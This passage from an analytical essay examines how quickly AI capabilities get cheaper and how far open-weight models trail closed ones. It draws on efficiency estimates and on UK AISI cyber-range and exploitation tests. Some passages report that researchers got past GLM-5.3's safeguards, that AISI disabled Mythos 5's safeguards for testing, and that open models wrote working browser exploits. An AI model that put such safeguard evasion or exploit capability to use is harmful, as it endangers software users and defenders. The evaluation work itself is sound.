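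The leaders also keep raising their budgets. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that each year chips provide 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make the same computation at least three times as effective. At those rates, the effective computation available on a fixed budget grows at least 4.5-fold a year, while a leader's grows at least 11-fold. After five years, the ratio between the two would have grown almost a hundredfold. Some companies have increased their spending faster. *Data Insights*, a series by the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and at close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

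Pilz and colleagues' clearest example of falling costs is image classification. Training a model to correctly classify 93% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a 200-fold fall in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year. Better algorithms had been halving the computation required for this task every nine months, and chips had been doubling their performance per dollar every two years. Together, these steady trends would cut the cost 3.6-fold a year, which explains nearly all of the fall.

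The leaders' advantage matters less when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can't do much better. Small actors can catch up completely on such tasks.

### How long a small budget has to wait

Suppose a capability costs *C* to create today and the cost falls by a factor *f* each year. A group with a budget of *B* can afford it after

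waiting time in years = ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln(*f*)

If the first model costs $100 million and the group has $100,000, the cost has to fall a thousandfold. That takes 6.3 years if costs fall threefold a year, and 3 years if they fall tenfold. A group with $1 million would wait 4.2 years at the slower rate, so ten times as much money saves only about two years.

If a discovery cut the cost 30-fold at the start, the wait would drop from 6.3 years to 3.2 at the slower rate, and from 3 years to 1.5 at the faster rate. Such a discovery therefore shortens the wait by less when costs are already falling quickly, but losing 18 months may hurt defenders more when they had only three years to prepare.

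The formula leaves out skilled people and training data, which a small group may lack even when it can afford the computation. It also assumes that *f* stays constant, but AI systems that do AI research could raise it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated that process with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency was improving. Progress kept accelerating in 0% of the slowest fifth of simulations and 85% of the fastest fifth.

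### The dispute over the rate

The usual estimate is that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls threefold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI made this estimate in 2024 from language models released between 2012 and 2023. They looked only at pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain AI, gives three- to sixtyfold.

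The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher took models released from 2023 to 2025 and scored them on an index of ten tests. For each of a series of scores, he tracked the least computation any model had used to reach it. The median decline was 16-fold a year. An average weighted towards the scores with better data was 57-fold, which he rounded up to 60. But the rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and the steepest was estimated from six models released within seven months.

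One critic replied that the results came mostly from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold, the average fell to 44-fold, and the critic conceded the point. The critic's other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests, and some test questions leak into the training data. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to running the model.

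Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. He and the critic each forecast how much less computation it would take to match a September 2025 DeepSeek model a year later. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold, so their forecasts were much closer to each other than to threefold.

Other researchers at Epoch AI had already tried Scher's method as a check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They found rates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and considered the method unreliable. They warned that it could produce absurd figures, since a fivefold difference between models released a month apart would imply a rate of 5^12 a year.

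Much of the gap between three and sixty comes from what each study counts. The threefold estimate leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason. It is also meant to measure progress in methods generally, while Scher measured how fast developers match performance that others have already achieved. Catching up is easier, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the computation.

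Catch-up is the right thing to measure when asking how soon small actors can follow. But distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so someone starting from published knowledge alone can't get some of the saving. That part doesn't count towards a cost collapse as defined here. The owners of the stronger models also have some control over distillation, since they can limit who uses their models.

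In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho gives a personal best guess that AI efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho finds even this rate somewhat suspicious, because it implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and whose designs are not that different. Better training data may explain much of the gain.

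Experiments on small models give lower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the published designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency improved by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over the period. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares training costs in dollars. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later the programmer Andrej Karpathy spent $73 on training a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost fell almost 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes roughly estimates that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and software that uses the chips more fully for 2.5.

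| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Wait for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 15 years |
| Byrnes | Dollar cost of matching GPT-2 | 2.5-fold | 7.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training | 10-fold | 3 years |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 2.5 years |
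| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 57-fold | 1.7 years |

Only the GPT-2 figure accounts for falling chip prices, which would shorten the other waits. The lowest rates come from training runs a small group could pay for, while the highest come from models whose developers often had stronger models to learn from. A group working alone with $100,000 would probably face a wait nearer the top of the table.

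### Discoveries that help large training runs most

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual improvements behind the threefold rate. They reversed one improvement at a time in a small modern language model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computation. The savings also overlapped, so the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain over the older design, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

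Unlike the others, two innovations saved more computation in larger training runs. The first was the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. In the experiments, a transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to larger models and estimate a saving of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023.

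The second innovation was DeepMind's 2022 rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it is trained on, which cut the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. Together, the two innovations improved efficiency about 1,300-fold. All the others in the reconstruction multiplied that by 2.6, for a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the two account for 88% of the progress.

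For very small training runs, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold over 11 years, or 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than chips were improving. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take 25 years.

The 352-fold saving may also be a misleading measure of how much cheaper any capability became. It compares a transformer with a hypothetical LSTM trained at the scale of 2023, long after developers had switched to transformers. In 2017, a transformer could have matched the best LSTMs with perhaps a 77th of the computation. That passes the threshold for a cost collapse, but those models could do very little by today's standards. The saving then grew because developers trained larger transformers, but this growth made no existing capability cheaper and benefited only people who could afford the larger models.

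The same problem affects forecasts. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each word. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as those. The second comparison is more relevant to someone hoping to copy today's best model cheaply, because they need a method that improves on the one its developer used.

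These results come from one set of experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 extrapolate by a factor of about 100,000. The estimates also exclude reasoning models and better data. Better data may favour small actors, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data gave a 12-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold from better model designs, though they suspect that data matters less in large models. Anyone can download the datasets they used, but the leading companies also spend billions of dollars a year on data that they keep private.

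A discovery that mainly helps large training runs can still reach small groups if a leading company uses it to build a better model and releases that model.

### What it costs to run a model

Companies usually charge for using a model by the token, which is a word or part of one. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price per token of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions had fallen by a factor of 40 a year. For other levels of performance, the price had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year.

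Prices per token exaggerate the fall in AI costs because newer models use many more tokens to answer a question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculated the cost of completing whole tests. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Some of this came from cheaper chips and from competition, which lowers prices without making models easier to run. To remove those effects, the paper looked at open-weight models, which many firms can offer, and adjusted for hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year.

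Prices fell fastest for the most capable models. On the science questions, the price of reaching a score in the highest group fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the threefold gain, because small models improve whenever a better large model is available to train them.

The best models have meanwhile become more expensive to use. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the leading models on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on one set of puzzles. A small group might be able to use a new capability at that price, but only a few times.

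Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that high inference costs may not last, because the price of a given capability falls quickly. If it falls five- to tenfold a year, a $3,000 task would cost $3 after three to four years. That would give defenders some time, but less than the 6.3 years in the training example.

A model that is cheaper to train can be more expensive to run. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one took roughly a tenth of the computation to train and performed better. But it cost about as much per token and used far more tokens, so it was more expensive to run.

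### Models that fit on a home computer

A model's size largely determines what hardware it needs. In *Small models, big threats*, a RAND study, Puri (2026) collected scores for more than 5,000 downloadable language models on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and other skills. The model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in one year.

At that rate, a capability could move from a rack of specialised chips to a good home computer in a year or two. But the best model on the list averaged only 52%, so the result covers modest abilities. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned small models to the tests, which would make the models less useful than their scores suggest. A separate Epoch AI review found that in 2025 the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

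Puri then estimated how much computing power several kinds of harmful campaign would need, including disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion. Puri based the size of each campaign on a real case. Consumer-grade hardware would be enough for nearly all of them. Ten older data-centre chips, which someone could buy second-hand for thousands of dollars, would cover even the highest estimates.

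These figures assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the job, which Puri admits nobody has fully proved. The evidence is better for fake sound and images. In the studies Puri cites, people recognised fakes made by small models only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Small models already do these tasks nearly as well as possible, so a larger model would add little and the leaders' advantage doesn't protect anyone. Models have much more room to improve at giving expert help with an unfamiliar laboratory experiment, and Puri's results don't show that small models can provide it.

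Restricting chips would not stop such campaigns either. Puri found that ordinary business and research uses, such as spotting spam and predicting protein shapes, took more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to block the campaigns would also block those uses.

### Is powerful AI cheap by default?

In *How powerful AI gets cheap*, Choussat (2025) argues that without government intervention, almost anyone will eventually be able to afford every capability of the leading models. Efficiency gains make all past capabilities cheaper, including ones that nobody should have. As an example, he takes an estimate that training a model to give scientific advice as good as a human expert's would need 10^35 operations, ten billion times as many as GPT-4 needed. He expects a leading company to be able to afford this by the early 2030s, and the cost to fall below $10 million by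 the end of that decade.

He compares AI with cryptography, which governments controlled for decades partly because it needed expensive machines. The US Navy paid $50,000 for each of its codebreaking machines in 1943, or about $1 million in today's money. Researchers published RSA in the late 1970s, but personal computers weren't powerful enough to run it until the early 1990s. As with the centrifuge, most people could use the discovery only after other costs had fallen.

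Choussat's dates depend heavily on how fast the cost of effective computation falls. He assumes that a dollar buys about three times as much each year, until physical limits and a shortage of new ideas slow the improvement around 2040. Over ten years, a threefold yearly fall cuts the cost 59,000-fold, but a twofold fall cuts it only about 1,000-fold. At the slower rate, a system that he expects to cost $5 million would cost nearly $300 million. Patel and Han's small-scale rate, combined with a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in chips, gives roughly a twofold fall. But if Ho's best guess is right, Choussat's assumed rate is too low.

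Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that algorithms have improved quickly partly because developers kept spending more. If that spending levels off, efficiency may improve more slowly for everyone. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, though he expects a future kind of AI to need far less computing.

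A reader of Scher's study suggested that the implications for governance are less serious if cheap models depend on distillation, which means training them to copy expensive ones. Somebody has to build the expensive model first, and governments can regulate a few large companies more easily than thousands of small groups. Regulating those companies would help only while they prevent others from copying their models.

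Another reader objected that Choussat had overlooked what the leaders could do with their most powerful systems, such as greatly improving security or sabotaging rival projects. He replied that this would be a huge government intervention, and that by "default" he meant what happens without one. He also accepts that for a period only the leaders will be able to afford a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues suggest using that period to build defences, for example by having the best models find software flaws before weaker ones can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

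Several proposed controls on AI depend on training staying expensive, because they require governments to monitor large collections of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if training a model took 10,000 advanced chips in 2022, better algorithms alone would reduce that to about 1,000 by 2024. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold for monitoring. *The Closing Window* concludes that the approach would probably fail if one consumer chip were ever enough. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.3-fold, training that costs as much as 10,000 chips would cost as much as one chip after 6.8 years. At Patel and Han's rate for small training runs, this would take about 13 years.

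## How long open models take to match closed ones

Several companies let anyone download their powerful AI models, so a small group can get one before it can afford to train its own. These open-weight models have recently been between two and ten months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The gap depends on the test and on how researchers measure it.

### What a release changes

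Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second and cost $2 an hour to rent, the computing alone would have cost about $8 million. Anyone who downloads the model pays only to run it.

For someone who could never have spent $8 million, the release of an open model has the same effect as a steep fall in the cost of creating one, even though nobody has discovered anything. But a published discovery would also make the next model cheaper to create, whereas people who rely on downloads can get only what developers choose to release.

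An open release matters most to people whom a closed developer would refuse to serve. Ordinary customers gain much less, since closed models are already fairly cheap to use. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, refuse dangerous requests, ban people and withdraw the model. Once a model's weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

The lag between closed and open models is the time defenders have before people who use open models get the same capability. It corresponds to *T* in Clancy's model, the number of years small organisations wait for what large ones already have. For AI models, *T* seems to be less than one year.

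### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as an open one and count the time between the two releases. Raschka did this with a general index of AI progress. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Four other major open releases since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out.

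The lag measured on the day an open model is released is the shortest wait for any score that model is the first open one to reach. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in January and 60 in May, and the best open model goes from 49 to 60 in August. The lag for a score of 60 is three months, but anyone who needed an open model that scored 50 has waited seven months.

Epoch AI's general index combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch found that the leading open models were on average three months, or about 7 points, behind the closed ones. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points. This change is too small to show that the gap is growing, because Epoch's uncertainty range for one leading open model, Kimi K2.6, runs from 148 to 159 points, which is wider than the gap.

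Researchers who compared open and closed models on 17 tests in 2026 found larger gaps. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public tests, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available. The researchers set thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and noted when a closed model and an open model first crossed each one. Open models took longer to match the lower scores, and this method counts those delays, so it tends to give longer lags than a comparison on release day.

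Results on public and private tests most likely differ because public questions leak into the training data or developers tune their models to do well on them, which seems to benefit developers of open models more. Part of the gap also has more mundane explanations. People who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, to keep the questions away from the developers, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. OpenAI also had access to one of the private mathematics tests, which may have helped closed models cross some thresholds early.

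The gap may be even larger in ordinary work. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open ones struggled even with those.

Trends over several years are harder to measure, because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each test suits models from a particular era, so judging all models by one fixed set is a mistake. In the 17-test comparison, the gap between open and closed models was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and had grown since. That result depends partly on which tests were in use at each date.

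### Hacking tests in July 2026

Defenders can't tell from a general score when a particular dangerous skill will become available, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and the hardest would normally need someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. The second is a "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

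The best open model AISI had tested was GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June. On the short tasks it did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives less weight to the cyber ranges because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or just the ability to carry out a long plan.

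Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of the 32-step test The Last Ones, then stalled. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts.

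The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI compared each with a closed model of similar ability on the short tasks, using the developers' advertised prices.

| Models compared | One full range attempt, closed and open | One short task, closed and open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

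DeepSeek's model did the short tasks for about a 45th of the price of a closed model released five months earlier. That is well past the tenfold threshold but weak evidence of a cost collapse, because prices also reflect profit margins and competition. The figures also cover only tasks that both models solved every time, which are probably the easier ones. On The Last Ones, where an attempt cost $1.19, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was never among the best at hacking.

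Moonshot's Kimi K3, another open model, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index but did much worse at hacking. In a joint British and American study in July, it scored 32.2% on hacking tests, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In one test of exploiting known software flaws, NIST found that Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome in none of 41 cases, while the best models averaged 20.

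The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill. This explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, safeguards on closed models slow the spread of dangerous skills even to people who never use those models.

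### Turning a frontier jump into a date

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before others had a similar model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploiting software flaws, and found that the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about 3 months ahead.

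Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at a level 262% above that of 2025, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, so more searching may explain much of the rise. One company claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, so open models may have been only slightly behind at recognising flaws from the start.

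When open models should match Mythos Preview at exploitation depends on whether they keep pace with the leading closed model or follow a steady trend of their own. If they stay four to seven months behind the leading closed model, they should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. If they follow their own trend, the jump in closed models' ability doesn't help them. Closed models would have reached the same level around November 2026 without the jump, so open models would follow four to seven months later, between March and June 2027. Allowing for Epoch's interval widens that range to between November 2026 and December 2027. AISI warned in July that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the jump.

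Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent check is useful. On Epoch's hacking index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and just below two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

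Epoch described this in October as a lag of six to seven months, which roughly agrees with AISI's four to seven once both are measured the same way. Epoch counted back from October, while AISI counts back from the day an open model comes out. When GLM-5.3 came out in August, GPT-5.4 was five to six months old, which is within AISI's range.

Epoch also tested GLM-5.3's ability to attack widely used software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model produced working exploits for six recent releases of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 worth of computing for each. A report on a Russian Linux site, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), says that a similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000, and that Mozilla fixed the Firefox flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it. We can't tell how far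 the cost has fallen without knowing what the same exploits would have cost a year earlier. But almost any small group could afford $1,000, and the failure on Chrome shows that the model can make an attack on one target affordable without doing the same for a similar target.

### The December comparison

Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit the model's hacking ability, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Removing data should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse requests, because a user would have to teach the model the missing skill instead of just removing a refusal. But Moonshot's stated aim concerns only the frontier, so an open model can meet it and still give everyone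 capabilities that only closed models had a few months earlier.

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had introduced in June, in cyber tests. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Both models had the same tools. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot provides it. Faisal (2026) gives the results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

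| Range | Attempts per model | Completed by Kimi K3.1 Pro | Completed by Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company network with basic security | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Doing Life Advanced, a harder version | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero Energy, a well-secured network | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks. Each successful attempt cost about $42, not counting failed attempts. If failed attempts cost about the same, one success costs roughly $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version. An individual could afford either amount.

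With so few attempts, AISI can't rule out modest differences between the models. A model that could complete Zero Energy 20% of the time would still fail all 12 attempts about 7% of the time. The simulated networks also had nobody defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success rates against a real company could be much lower. These omissions matter less for the lag, because both models faced the same conditions.

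Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed 11 days later. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same. Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview, so the ability to attack networks like these went from a restricted model to a free download in at most about seven months. On this evidence, open developers kept up with the leading closed model after the jump instead of falling back to a slower trend.

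The evidence is weaker for exploitation, the skill in which Epoch measured the jump. AISI did not test exploitation in December, and Moonshot tried to reduce that skill. GLM-5.3's score suggests that open models were close by August, but nobody has shown that one has caught up.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models completed Zero Energy in every attempt that ran to the end, and GPT-6 Astra was already on Epoch's list in October. A lag of four to seven months suggests that an open model will be able to do the same in the first half of 2027. AISI is slightly more cautious and expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

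### Biology

The lag in biology may be similar. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, although the tasks could have had harmful uses.

How much this lag matters depends on how much the closed models help their users. In Active Site's trial, the leading models of mid-2025 did not clearly help novices complete laboratory work, even without their biological safety filters. If open models are at most ten months behind, anyone could download a model of about that general ability by mid-2026. The trial is therefore also fairly reassuring evidence about what people could do with such a model.

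It is less reassuring about newer models. A similar trial of today's best closed models would probably take longer than any of the lags measured here, so comparable open models would be available before the trial produced a result, and no one could withdraw them.

### Why the real lag may differ

Companies often have better models than the ones they have released. For example, Anthropic's November papers on lattice cryptography came from a model that outsiders can't use, so none of these comparisons include that model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Outside defenders can't prepare with a model they don't have, so their preparation time should be measured from the release date. But a capability that already exists in a laboratory will probably take longer to reach everyone than the published lags suggest.

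Tuning models to tests can make open models look better than they are, but other errors make them look worse. AISI didn't adjust its tests to get the best out of each open model, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Users can also keep building tools for an open model and retraining it long after its release, so a model that falls short of a closed one on the first day may match it a few months later.

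Hardware is a more practical obstacle. Kimi K3, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro is based on, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about as much memory as 44 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. The model uses only some of its parameters for each word, but all of them have to be in memory for it to run at a useful speed.

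Few small groups own such a machine, but they can rent one or pay a hosting company by the token. AISI ran the open models in its July tests through outside hosts. A hosting company can monitor and ban its customers much as a closed developer can, but a banned customer can try one of the many other hosts.

Anyone willing to rent computers has to wait about six months for an open model that matches a closed one. A group that wants to keep its work entirely on its own computer has to use a smaller model and wait longer, perhaps a year for one that fits on a consumer graphics card.

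## From historical rates to a forecast for AI

Estimates of the chance of at least one sudden discovery within ten years range from 1% to 66%, depending on whether they are based on past technologies, algorithms or ciphers. A forecast for AI has to start from one of these rates and then allow for AI doing some of the research.

### The rates on one scale

| Source | Cases | Event counted | Rate per year | Chance within a decade |
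|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Technology trends | A jump of at least a century of progress | 0.1% | 1% |
| Sherry and Thompson | Problems with a quadratic algorithm | A linear one | 0.5% | 5% |
| Sempere | Technologies that jump at some point | The first big jump | 1% | 10% |
| Sherry and Thompson | Problems with a cubic algorithm | A quadratic one | 1.55% | 14% |
| Bernstein | 48 ciphers that survived round 1 | A break that runs on an ordinary computer | 2.8% | 24% |
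| Bernstein | The same 48 ciphers | Any break | 6% | 45% |
| Bernstein | All 69 ciphers posted in 2017 | Any break | 11% | 66% |

An average of the seven rates would be meaningless because they count different kinds of events, from a very tall pyramid in the first row to, in the last, a cipher somewhat weaker than its designers promised. The spread shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of reference class. Even the two rows about technology in general differ tenfold, because Sempere's 1% applies only to technologies that will eventually jump, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance which ones those are.

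The 66% figure also depends on a constant rate, but attackers broke about 34 per 100 ciphers a year in the first 13 months and about 6 per 100 a year after that. If they had continued at the early rate, only about ten of the ciphers would have been unbroken in late 2023, instead of 36.

A rate can fall like this even if no cipher gets harder to break. Suppose that half of 100 new ciphers are weak, with a 50% chance of failing each year, and the other half are strong, with a 2% chance. On average, 26 fail in the first year. After five years almost all the weak ones have failed, and fewer than 4% of the remaining ciphers fail in the sixth. Forecasts should therefore use the early rate for new ciphers and the later rate for old ones.

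### Updating a rate when nothing happens

A forecaster who starts with a rate from the table can adjust it to the history of one capability. The usual method treats the true rate as uncertain and describes the uncertainty with a gamma distribution. This acts like an imaginary earlier record of *a* events in *b* years, called the prior. After *k* real events in *t* years, the new estimate is

yearly rate = (*a* + *k*) ÷ (*b* + *t*)

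Laser enrichment, for example, has gone 54 years without a cost collapse. A forecaster who started with a rate of 1% a year, and gave it the same weight as observing one event in 100 years, would now estimate 1 ÷ 154, or 0.65% a year. If the cost had collapsed once in those 54 years, the estimate would be 2 ÷ 154, or 1.3% a year.

When *a* = 1 and no event has occurred, the chance of at least one in the next *T* years is *T* ÷ (*b* + *t* + *T*). For lasers, the chance over the next decade falls from 9.1% to 6.1%.

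The weight of the prior matters as much as the rate. Treating the same 1% as ten events in 1,000 years would lower the estimate only to 0.95%, while treating it as a tenth of an event in ten years would lower it to 0.16%. A forecaster with a large set of very similar cases should choose the heavy prior, but few dangerous capabilities have such a set.

### Adjusting for AI

The formula also treats every year alike, although a year in which AI does much of the research may produce many more discoveries than a year in the 1970s did. In 2020, Sempere tried to allow for AI's special features. His survey had implied a 10% chance that a technology would ever have a large, robust discontinuity and, for technologies that do, a rate of 1% a year. He raised these figures to 30% and 2% for AI, which increases the chance of a discontinuity within a decade from about 1% to about 5.5%.

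Sempere admitted that the adjustment wasn't principled. He made it partly because GPT-3 might have been a jump, but readers replied that OpenAI had spent more and got roughly the improvement expected from an existing trend. One reader calculated that even a secret trillion-dollar project, ten thousand times the size of the largest project at the time, would have put AI less than four years ahead of its spending trend. Sempere also acknowledged that his rates might hold only while humans do the research.

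The simplest adjustment is to count research effort instead of years. If ten times as many people work on a problem, one year might count as ten. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, give a reason to count it as fewer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they point out that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, yet the field still depends on the transformer, which was introduced in 2017. They cite an analysis of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If discoveries grow only with the square root of effort, ten times the effort produces about three times as many discoveries.

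It is harder to say how much research done by AI will add. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that AI has improved quickly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and much less on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon take over all of science, but it is much less reassuring about ciphers and algorithms, because anyone can check a claimed attack by running it. These fields also have the highest rates in the table. New laboratory methods take longer to check because somebody has to do the experiment.

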